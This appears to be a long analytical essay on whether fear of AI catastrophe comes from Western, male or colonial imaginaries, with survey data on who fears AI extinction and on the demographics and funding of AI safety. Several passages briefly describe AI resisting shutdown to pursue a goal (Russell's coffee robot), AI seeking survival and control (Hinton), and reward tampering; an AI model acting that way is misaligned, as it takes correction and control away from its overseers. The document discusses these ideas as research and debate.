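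Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressure among existential risks, so the two fears have appeared side by side in the founding literature, but this doesn't show that one produced the other. If Ali is right, people who worry about white decline should tend to worry more about AI, which a survey could check. His argument that warnings of extinction serve to preserve Western power is harder to accept, since many of the people who give them want to halt a technology in which American companies lead. The argument fits better with proposals to let a few Western companies continue and stop everyone else.

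In a 2024 article, Kerry McInerney, who researches gender and technology at Cambridge, argued that American talk of an AI arms race with China revives the "yellow peril", the old fantasy of Asian hordes overrunning the West. Scholars call the updated version techno-Orientalism, which pictures Asian people as technically brilliant but cold, obedient and not quite individuals.

Some worries about Chinese AI don't depend on this imagery. China's government uses AI for surveillance and says it wants to lead the field, and anyone may object to that. The imagery matters when it leads people to assume that Chinese leaders and scientists could not fear losing control of AI as Americans do, and so could never keep an agreement to slow down. People who believe this will accept a larger risk of catastrophe to win the AI race, so those who fear extinction have their own reason to want McInerney's criticism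 heard.

### Men who make life

McInerney also worked with Cave, Dihal and Eleanor Drage on *Who Makes AI?*, the most systematic study of gender in these films. They began with 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020 and found AI in 142. Of those, 86 featured people or companies that make AI.

| Makers of AI on screen | Number |
|---|---|
| Men | 88 |
| Male robots, aliens, animals or AIs | 10 |
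| Companies led by men | 9 |
| Women | 7 |
| Female non-humans | 2 |
| Total | 116 |

Of the 116 AI makers that Cave and colleagues count in films, nine (8%) are female, including an alien from *Transformers* and a company run by a smiling emoji. The earliest of the nine appears in *Austin Powers*, from 1997. The films present 38 makers as geniuses, and 37 of them are male. Cave and colleagues compare the 8% with women's 22% share of AI jobs, though the 22% figure is recent and the films cover a century.

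The count supports Cave and colleagues' main concern, that films may discourage women from entering the field. It is less directly relevant to machine revolt. In 19 of the films, a man fulfils a desire by creating a humanlike AI, such as a replacement for someone he has lost or an ideal lover. Cave and colleagues connect this with "womb envy", the idea that men build artificial life because they cannot give birth. They trace the idea to a 1973 report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, which is some evidence that it is not only a feminist one. But we cannot learn why engineers build AI by counting film plots.

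In these stories, the machines often leave their creators. In one that the historian Tobias Higbie described to Michigan Public (2025), a female machine becomes conscious, frees herself and "leaves the loser behind". He reads the story as expressing a fear of growing dependent on tools that "won't love us back".

### Hinton's maternal machines

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that developers should give AI something like "maternal instincts". He expects any capable AI to try to survive and gain more control, whatever its other goals, and he doubts that people could keep a much more intelligent system submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution made her care about the baby, so she doesn't want to lose the instinct. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to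 build this into a machine.

Feminists had questioned the idea of a maternal instinct long before Hinton's analogy. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick described mothering as work that people, including men, learn by doing. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that human mothers' commitment depends heavily on circumstances, and that mothers without help or food have often abandoned infants. If they are right, Hinton's analogy is less reassuring than it sounds, because he needs a disposition that holds in every situation, including ones its designers never tested, and mothers are not an example of that.

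The image of the devoted mother also resembles that of the devoted servant. Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* likens the robot nursemaid in Isaac Asimov's story "Robbie" (1940) to the loyal Black "Mammy" of *Gone with the Wind*. Slaveholders liked to believe that such women loved the children they were forced to raise. A designer who makes a worker love its owners removes the danger of revolt without asking whether the worker has a grievance. This objection is serious, but only if machines can have interests of their own.

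Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a different objection at the same conference. She thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Ruddick's account helps explain Li's worry. Ruddick held that mothers must protect children and also help them grow until they can manage on their own. Humanity would never equal a superintelligence, so the superintelligence's care might never end.

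Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and lose little. He would still be proposing a system that values people's welfare for its own sake and would not choose to stop doing so. He also deserves some credit from feminists for rejecting the assumption that people can be safe only by dominating their machines.

### Machines in other countries' stories

Dihal thinks fear of machine revolt is weaker in stories from outside the West, as we would expect if it came mainly from Western slavery and empire. In The Good Robot's *Decolonising AI Narratives with Kanta Dihal*, she calls the idea that humans and intelligent machines must contend for supremacy "very much an Anglophone Western narrative". Some older philosophies in Japan and China treat humans as one kind of intelligent being among many, which leaves room for intelligent machines. She told Orinoco Comms' *Research Comms Podcast* that the films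 that most influenced the British public's view of AI were *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and *I, Robot*. Japan's best-known robots are Astro Boy and Doraemon, a friendly blue cat from the future.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. *R.U.R.* is Czech, and Osamu Tezuka drew a robot revolt in his comic *Metropolis* (1949) before he created Astro Boy. Stories about friendly robots can also hide exclusion. Dihal points out that enthusiasm for care robots in Japan and South Korea rests partly on the claim that too few people are available to look after the old, although plenty of people abroad could do the work if those countries considered them suitable.

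Chinese computer scientists who grew up with different stories share the same fear. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Hinton and Bengio in 2024 to warn of extreme risks from AI, and other Chinese researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They read the same papers as their Western colleagues, but their agreement still makes it unlikely that people must absorb Hollywood's slave-revolt stories to find the argument convincing.

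### The argument without the story

The technical argument differs from *R.U.R.* in what drives the machine. Radius resents his makers and wants to be master, whereas the machine in the usual argument about misaligned goals seeks neither revenge nor power for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has reason to stop anyone switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The argument doesn't depend on the robot's colour, sex or feelings about its work, and a reader who has never heard of a slave revolt can follow it.

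In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) harshly criticises science fiction's influence on AI research, but he still summarises Russell's concern fairly, as one about simplistic reasoning rather than a "will to power". He is less fair to Bostrom, objecting that software would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, when Bostrom's argument requires only that control would be a useful means to other ends.

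Defenders of the argument still have to show that real systems will pursue goals as single-mindedly as the coffee robot. Stories may help persuade readers of this, though their influence goes unacknowledged. Readers who have seen *The Terminator* find it natural that a clever machine would make long plans and defend itself. If they accept this without evidence, the argument will seem stronger to them than it is.

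### Which dangers people picture

Stories are also likely to influence which failures researchers look for. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews, held in the summer of 2020, with 25 scholars who work on AI and its future. All of them found it unhelpful that familiar stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, which attract less attention and so less advertising money. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. They also did not measure any effect on research.

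Stories of machine revolt plausibly draw more study to catastrophes with a villain than to those without one. A funder can picture a single machine that hides its plans more easily than thousands of dull systems in banks, hospitals and ministries that each work as intended while people gradually lose the ability to overrule them. No film has made the second scenario famous. If imagery influences funding in this way, the first kind of danger should receive more grant money than its estimated probability and severity justify. Nobody appears to have checked this against grant records, and a funder could reply that the first kind is simply worse.

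Fiction can also correct misconceptions. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that stories let the public examine a scenario and dismiss it if it is unfounded, and that they can lend credibility to a fear that at first sounds too far-fetched to take seriously. In 1990, fiction was one of the few places to discuss machines escaping human control.

Developers train language models on text that includes a century of fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and some safety researchers suspect that a model may learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. If they are right, the old fear of slave revolt behind these stories, though never evidence that AI is dangerous, could add slightly to the danger. The critics, who demand other stories about AI for the sake of justice, would then have an engineering reason to want them too.

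## Surveys of who worries about AI catastrophe

Surveys can ask people directly whether they fear an AI catastrophe, so they can test whether the fear is mainly held by Western men in a way that close reading of plays and films can't. But surveys with similar headlines often measure different things. Many ask about general unease, such as whether AI will do more harm than good or is advancing too fast. A few ask whether people fear that AI will end humanity, and others ask people to rank AI against their other worries. A woman who dislikes what chatbots do to her children's homework may find talk of extinction absurd, and a man who thinks AI could well kill everyone may still worry more about his rent.

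### Where the gender gap closes

Unease about AI has grown quickly in the United States. In June 2026, 52% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that the spread of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but were more pessimistic about it.

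Women were more uneasy than men. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 43% of women and 36% of men in the February survey expected AI to have a bad effect on society, and that women were half as likely as men to expect a good one. More women than men (68% to 58%) also thought AI was advancing too quickly. Unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain this gap, because women were almost as likely as men to use chatbots, though men used them more often and had heard more about AI. A commentary in Social Europe on a survey of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries reports that men were more positive about AI in all nine countries.

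In a PNAS Nexus study, political scientists tried to explain the gender gap using a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. According to Caltech, where one of them works, they attribute part of it to risk orientation (how willing someone is to gamble) and part to risk exposure (how much that person stands to lose). Women rated AI as riskier than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers described the job gains from AI as certain. This suggests that women objected more to the uncertainty than to the technology. In 2023 polls by the research group Rethink Priorities, men were also about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause in AI development.

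The most detailed recent figures on extinction itself, rather than unease or policy, come from YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 American adults that ended on 2 April. YouGov asked how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% said very or somewhat concerned. YouGov also asked them what effect they expected AI to have on society. The last column below comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 survey in which a different sample of 1,128 Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list.

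| Americans | Expect AI to be bad for society | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Very concerned that it will | Name AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 45% | 16% | 16% |
| Women | 50% | 46% | 20% | 17% |
| White | 48% | 43% | 14% | 16% |
| Black | 30% | 45% | 25% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 47% | 27% | 20% |
| Income under $50,000 | 47% | 49% | 22% | 15% |
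| $50,000 to $100,000 | 45% | 44% | 14% | 16% |
| $100,000 or more | 37% | 43% | 15% | 21% |

Women were ten percentage points more likely than men to expect AI to be bad for society, but only one point more likely to be concerned that it would end the human race. With about 550 respondents of each sex, chance could easily hide a real difference of five points. But the August survey, which asked different people a different question, also found almost no difference between the sexes. Neither survey provides evidence that fear of extinction is mainly a male concern.

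The PNAS Nexus explanation may account for the contrast. If women are warier of AI partly because they have more to lose from it, at work or through harassment, the gap should narrow for a danger that threatens everyone equally. If women are also more averse to risk in general, they would still be slightly more worried. The small differences fit this pattern, with 20% of women and 16% of men very concerned.

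Psychologists have also measured fear of a machine revolt. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* compared 1,151 men and women on nine kinds of anxiety about AI. Women scored 3.10 on fear of a revolt and men 2.95, while men were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to AI. The difference on revolt is tiny compared with the variation within each sex, and an occasional difference this large is to be expected by chance when making nine comparisons. Men and women therefore probably fear a machine revolt about equally.

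### Race, income and education

Race makes more difference than sex, and in the opposite direction from what critics would predict. Among Black respondents, 25% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, as were 27% of Hispanic respondents, compared with 14% of white respondents. However, white Americans were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, and Black Americans the least.

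Only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic people answered YouGov's question, so either figure could be wrong by about nine points. But the two groups combined differ from white respondents by more than chance would easily produce. The difference is in how strongly people felt; the shares who were concerned at all were much closer. YouGov didn't ask for reasons, but distrust of the authorities may be one.

If Ali's argument about "white crisis" is right, people who fear white decline should be especially afraid of AI. YouGov did not ask about white decline, so its survey does not test this directly, but its finding that white Americans are no more concerned than others fits poorly with his argument. Concern also differed little by party, at 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans.

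Differences by income are less certain. Concern was six percentage points higher among Americans in households with less than $50,000 a year than among those in households with $100,000 or more, but this gap could be due to chance. The poorer group was also more likely to be unsure. Among those with an opinion, about 60% of the poorer group and 48% of the richer group were concerned. Education shows a similar pattern, with 59% of people without a college degree and 47% of graduates concerned.

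Working in technology seems to make little difference to how worried people are. In another survey, YouGov asked about concern that any technology, not just AI, would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of Americans overall. Many people in the industry never build AI, so this is weak evidence about staff at the leading laboratories.

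YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to answer surveys online, then weights the answers to match the population. Weighting corrects for having too few women or too many graduates, but not for other ways in which people who join survey panels may differ from those who don't. The April figures also predate the break-ins by AI agents that summer and Coxon's resignation in September, either of which could have raised concern, possibly more in some groups than in others.

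### Fear without priority

YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about extinction from AI rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. Less than two months later, only 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. This figure was lower because YouGov had asked people to compare dangers, and many chose others. Nuclear war was
 named by 55%, climate change by 34%, a pandemic by 26% and an asteroid by 22%.

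Respondents could choose only three causes, so someone who feared AI a great deal might have left it out because they feared three other things more. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other causes. Democrats chose AI less often than Republicans did, 12% against 18%, even though they were at least as concerned in the later survey that AI would end humanity. The question also didn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, since someone who considered it practically impossible could still choose three causes.

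When YouGov asked this question in nine Western countries, between 9% and 16% of respondents named AI and between 53% and 65% named nuclear war. YouGov took this as a sign that an AI apocalypse "features low" among the likely causes, which fairly describes the ranking. But nearly half of Americans say they are concerned when asked about AI alone, so these figures don't show that 84% or more of Westerners are unworried.

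The same gap appears when people rank political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

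By those figures, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. About a third of the voters who listed AI therefore expected extinction, only slightly more than the 27% of all voters who did. The fraction is rough because of rounding, but people who treat AI as a leading political issue apparently do so mostly for other reasons, perhaps their jobs or their children.

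The headline "Don't care" is therefore too harsh. A voter limited to two issues may choose the cost of living and health care because politicians can act on them this year. Or she may have said that extinction was likely without thinking it through, as people often do when a pollster raises a subject they rarely discuss. Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives, and that their opinions could then change quickly.

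Pollsters find more concern about AI when they allow more answers or ask about a longer period. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that the British research firm Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety, but others were thinking of jobs or criminals. Jain's 6% and Public First's third both measure priority, not how many people expect AI to end humanity.

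### India's two answers

The critics also claim that the worry is Western. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew study of 25 countries, offers some support for this claim as it applies to general unease. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 24% in Nigeria and 19% in India. But the share in Brazil was 48%, nearly as high as in the United States, and the lowest share was in wealthy South Korea, at 16%. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in many of the 25 countries, so the gender gap in unease extends well beyond the English-speaking world.

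In a survey a few months later, India was at the opposite end of the scale. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports the answers of Generation Z, the youngest adults, from an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025. In India, 40% of this group said the dangers of AI were a "very serious" global problem. Only the United States had as high a figure.

| Country | Adults more concerned than excited (Pew) | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
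|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% |
| Kenya | 31% | 34% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% |
| Japan | 28% | 12% |
| India | 19% | 40% |

Indians probably did not become twice as worried in half a year, since Pew and GlobeScan asked different questions of different people. Pew asked respondents to weigh concern against excitement, and 39% of Indians said they felt both equally. Those respondents could, without contradiction, have told GlobeScan that AI's dangers were very serious. Trust in government may also help explain the difference. People can regard a danger as serious while expecting the authorities to handle it, and in Pew's survey 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans.

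The samples differ at least as much. Pew interviewed Indian adults in person and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. About a quarter gave none of the three answers to the question about concern and excitement. GlobeScan surveyed people online, which leaves out much of rural India, and reported results only for young people. Age alone probably doesn't explain GlobeScan's higher figure, because Pew found young adults less concerned than their elders in most countries. The online sample, in which more people will have read about AI, and the wording of the question are more likely causes.

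Italy moved in the other direction, from joint first in Pew's list to near the bottom of GlobeScan's. A critic arguing that worry about AI is a Western preoccupation could cite Pew, and an opponent could cite GlobeScan, where young people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya were more alarmed than those in any country of continental Europe. Neither survey is evidence about fear of extinction, because "the dangers of artificial intelligence" include unemployment, fraud and surveillance. GlobeScan discusses its results mainly in terms of jobs.

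Public First surveyed 15 countries, including seven emerging economies. According to GZERO Media's account, respondents in Nigeria were the most hopeful that AI would improve society, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. The result for India is consistent with Pew's. Hope about AI often rests on economic growth, which a country with many young people looking for work has reason to want. People who are hopeful for this reason can also believe that AI could escape human control.

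The international figures therefore leave the critics' claim about the West largely untested. Pew and GlobeScan asked about AI in general, and YouGov asked about extinction only in Western countries. A fair test would be to ask representative samples in, say, Lagos, Delhi and Chicago the April question about the end of the human race, using the same interview method in each city.

### What worries AI researchers most

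Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. An answer could fall under more than one topic, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What researchers said worried them most | Share of answers |
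|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not concerned about AI catastrophe. The survey does show that extinction isn't the first thing most of them think of, and more of them complained about hype. Newspapers that quote only the most alarmed scientists give a misleading picture of the profession. Some respondents explicitly rejected the idea of a rogue superintelligence, including one who worried instead about how armies and "profit-hungry corporations" would use much less intelligent machines.

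But a researcher can think the existential risk from AI is substantial without naming it as her top worry. She might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and be almost certain that criminals will use AI to defraud millions of people. Asked what worries her most, she may well say fraud, because it is already happening and she might be able to help prevent it. If all 3,718 researchers reasoned this way, none would name existential risk in the survey, even though they all put it at 10%. The low ranking is therefore compatible with the latest AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

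Someone may also name extinction because it would be so terrible, while considering it very unlikely. Answers to the open question depend on how probable a harm seems, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how much the respondent has been reading about it. The answers are therefore a poor guide to what researchers expect to happen, although they are a good guide to what occupies them.

The ranking also depends on how finely the coder divides the topics. Fears about superintelligence appear under existential risk, alignment and control, the development of advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, although the true share would be somewhat lower if some answers appear under more than one heading. Critics' concerns are likewise split among bias, inequality, the concentration of power, the conduct of technology companies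 (2.1%) and development for profit (3.2%), which total 17.5%, again with possible double counting.

Bias ranked only slightly above existential risk, at 4.5%, inequality was almost level with it, and the lack of public participation in decisions about AI came last, at 0.1%. Dismissing existential risk for its low rank would therefore mean dismissing several of the critics' own subjects too. Researchers evidently worry most about what users will do with AI once it is released. Karanam observes that this emphasis resembles the position of technological optimists who want governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development.

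The survey is less informative about who worries. About the same proportion of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk, so the concern is not limited to company staff. Karanam gives no figures by sex or country, which would have been especially valuable because the sample covers more than 90 countries.

### The worried and those who speak for them

In the United States, the people who fear extinction from AI differ from the people who made that fear well known. Women are probably a small majority of the worried, because they slightly outnumber men in the adult population and are about as likely to be concerned. The Americans most likely to be very concerned are Black, Hispanic or living on less than $50,000 a year. The people who voice the fear in public are more often computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies. There are too few of these public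 figures for a survey of the general population to describe them.

Critics who call the fear of extinction a preoccupation of wealthy white men are therefore wrong, at least in the United States, where roughly 45% of Black and Hispanic Americans share it. They may still be right about who gets to describe the danger and propose the remedies. The surveys also don't refute Whittaker's complaint that society acts only when a danger reaches the privileged. But critics who speak on behalf of marginalized people have to take account of what those people tell pollsters.

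Defenders of the existential-risk framing can't claim these people as a constituency either. Few voters who expect extinction treat AI as a leading issue, and more Americans worry about harms that exist now. In YouGov's April survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 52% about the power of surveillance states and 37% about AI reinforcing society's biases, compared with 18% about the end of the human race. But the concerns overlap, since 81% were at least somewhat concerned about deepfakes and 45% about extinction, which means at least a quarter were concerned about both.

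Public worry is also weak evidence that the danger is real. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, and many have learned about it from films or from the same prominent men whose judgment the critics question. The polls can correct assumptions about who is afraid, but they provide much less information about what people fear. A Hispanic woman on a low income who tells YouGov she is very concerned may have in mind a machine that escapes its makers, a war that AI starts by mistake, or a government that uses AI and no longer needs people like her. Each would call for a different policy, and her answer doesn't show which one she fears.

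## Who makes the case for existential risk

People in every part of the American public fear extinction from AI. A much smaller group argues the case in papers, interviews and grant applications, and critics have described that group harshly. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI* objects, without giving a count, that both the pundits who dread AI and those who promote it are mostly privileged white men, and that they seldom mention scholars of colonialism.

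The demographics of AI safety are hard to measure because nobody keeps a register of the field. Estimates have to rely on surveys of volunteers, the records of a training fellowship and lists of reviewers. Each figure also needs to be compared with the rest of AI. If both groups are 70% men, critics have identified a problem with the AI field in general rather than with concern about extinction.

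### The effective altruists

Effective altruism supplied much of the field's early money and many of its early staff, although many members work on malaria or farm animals instead. Rethink Priorities surveys the movement regularly, and 2,078 people responded in 2024. Men made up 69% of respondents and women 26%. Three-quarters identified as white, 10% as Asian and 5% as having more than one racial identity. Of those who named a university, nearly 80% had attended one in the world's top 200, and almost 30% one in the top 25. The published results include no income figures, so they can't be used to test the charge that members are wealthy.

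According to *EA Survey 2024*, 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. More than four-fifths of the world's people live in low- and middle-income countries. In reply to a reader's question, the survey team said that these countries together accounted for about 7% of the sample, and that about half of this group was in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

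The respondents are volunteers, and Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed members are less likely to reply. Even so, the critics' description broadly fits.

It is less clear whether the movement's make-up affects its priorities. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, men and white respondents were more likely than others to prioritise longtermist causes, even after controlling for age and involvement. In 2024, men wanted to give these causes only slightly more of the movement's resources, and ethnicity made no substantial difference. Engagement made a much larger difference, with highly engaged members giving longtermist causes 39% of resources and other members giving them 30%. Recruiting more women might therefore change the movement's priorities only slightly, if the women who joined resembled those already in it.

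### Women in AI safety and in AI

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on two forums. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Men and women in the sample also differed on basic questions about the field, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. This is weak evidence that a more gender-balanced field would choose different projects, because the sample included only a dozen or so women.

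The AI safety fellowship MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, responded to the survey with its own figures. In winter 2023–24, it had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve for every woman among its mentors. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* presents MATS's later records, which cover the four cohorts up to summer 2026.

Most of the comparison figures come from LinkedIn. Carrier Management (2026) reports LinkedIn's analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries, and Fortune (2026) gives LinkedIn's figure for new American hires. WomenTech Network lists estimates for all AI professionals.

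| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, United States, 2025 | 34% |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 | 31% |
| AI roles at companies outside the AI industry | 31% |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% |
| People hired into American AI jobs, 2025 | 26% |
| Executive posts at AI companies | 13% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 26% |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 31% |
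| MATS applicants who met the mentors' standard, summer 2026 | 28% |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | 20% |
| Alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio, 2024 | about 10% |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | 8% |

People now trying to enter AI safety are about as likely to be women as people who already work in AI. The established safety researchers AE Studio sampled in 2024 were less likely to be women, and chance can't explain the difference between their 10% and the AI workforce's 30% in a sample of 125. Self-selection might explain part of it, since AE Studio recruited from forums with mostly male readers. The whole industry has a smaller share of women at the top than at the bottom, but MATS's mentors were more heavily male than even AI company executives.

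The proportion of women among MATS applicants rose across the four cohorts, from 24% to 27%, 29% and 31%. Among applicants who met the mentors' standard, it was 30%, 21%, 31% and 28%, with no trend. MATS introduced a centralised, partly blinded review for the summer 2026 cohort, in which 8.3% of men and 7.0% of women met the standard, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Selection therefore seems to explain little of the imbalance, which depends more on who applies and who stays long enough to become a mentor.

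### The West, and the ethics conferences

There is less data than one would expect on who works in AI ethics, and the best figure concerns the people the field studies. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at the field's main conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). In 84% of them, every participant was Western. This doesn't show who wrote the papers, but it suggests that researchers who worried about present harms also drew most of their evidence from the West in those years.

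The effective altruism movement can be roughly compared with AI research in general by country. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) looked at 522 AI papers from 2018 to 2021 that used crowdworkers. Of the first authors, 55% were in the United States, 13% in the European Union and 9% in China. With Britain, Canada and Switzerland included, about 77% were in North America or western Europe. Among respondents to the 2024 effective altruism survey, about 85% were in North America or Europe, counting all of Europe. The movement is somewhat more Western than that sample of papers, though less American.

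Effective altruism may differ most from the rest of AI in its racial makeup. The AI industry and its research conferences depend heavily on people born in China and India, whereas only a tenth of the effective altruists surveyed identified as Asian. This comparison is also rough, because the survey used American racial categories that don't translate well to other countries.

By these figures, most of the narrowness the critics describe is common to the AI field as a whole. The senior ranks of AI safety were unusually male in 2024, and the movement behind much of AI safety is whiter and slightly more Western than the wider field. Critics can cite these differences as evidence that the fear of extinction in particular comes from a narrow group, but the differences are smaller than the percentages alone suggest.

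### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety, and in 2024 AE Studio noted that the funder planned to double its spending on global catastrophic risks within a few years. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes. The leading AI companies pay for their own safety teams.

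How much AI safety funding reaches the Global South is poorly documented. A machine-written abstract of *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil-society work on AI safety as small and concentrated in the Global North, with less than 0.1% of global AI funding. This is weak support for the claim that little of the money reaches the Global South, which critics often treat as obvious. Counting grants by the recipient's country would settle the question.

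Coefficient Giving spends heavily on people in poor countries through its global health programme, which has paid for malaria prevention in Africa. A decolonial critic would reply that somebody other than the recipients chose the purpose of this help. The objection is fair but limited, though parents whose children receive mosquito nets may care less about who made that choice.

A couple with billions of dollars can also steer a young field without meaning to, because researchers go where there are salaries. Funders may influence what members of a movement think their peers believe, too. In AE Studio's second survey, of about 250 effective altruists, respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but expected other members to put AI first. AE Studio attributed this to members mistaking the main funders' priorities for the movement's. However, it had excluded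 anyone working on technical alignment from the survey, which was bound to lower AI's rating. In Rethink Priorities' larger survey later that year, AI risk and global health tied for first place, and respondents would on average have given 35% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 37% to helping people now. The funder's interest in catastrophe is close to what committed members want, but people outside the movement have no say in it.

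### What safety researchers study

Critics usually take AI safety to mean the study of extinction, as do many of its supporters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked this against the published research. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential works. They found 2,783 papers this way and kept 383 after removing any that were too narrow or whose authors gave no clear safety motive.

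The reviewers sorted the papers by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails because some of its training labels were wrong. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, followed by systems built to the wrong specification. Other groups covered weak control over a system's goals, unsafe trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", covered machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included a few theoretical papers on existential risk. Summarizing the review later in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical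 remedies.

The method favours this result. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so the search picks up papers by engineers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also left out forums such as LessWrong and most papers without peer review, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. A paper can also serve the goal of preventing extinction without mentioning it. Researchers worried about superintelligence helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, yet the best-known paper on it reads as ordinary engineering.

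The search closed on 1 November 2023, before most of the field's growth. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted at conferences between 2020 and 2025, 1,282 date from 2025. These newer papers may not have the same mix of subjects.

Still, the review should change how both sides count safety researchers. If AI safety includes everyone who makes AI systems more reliable, then safety researchers are a large part of the machine-learning profession and will look much like it. The critics describe a smaller group, the people who argue publicly about extinction, and a survey of a whole field doesn't show what they are like. Even the broad definition takes in little work on the critics' own subjects. At the four machine-learning conferences where most safety research appears, Silva found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics, less than 1%. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety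 papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, where the critics publish. Ethics researchers publish about two-thirds of their work at mainstream conferences, so if the two groups meet, it will probably be there.

### How far the field has widened

Defenders can reply that much of this description is out of date. Concordia AI works on safety in Beijing, the ILINA Program trains researchers in Nairobi, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales studies catastrophe policy for Spanish-speaking countries. African researchers have also drafted their own agenda.

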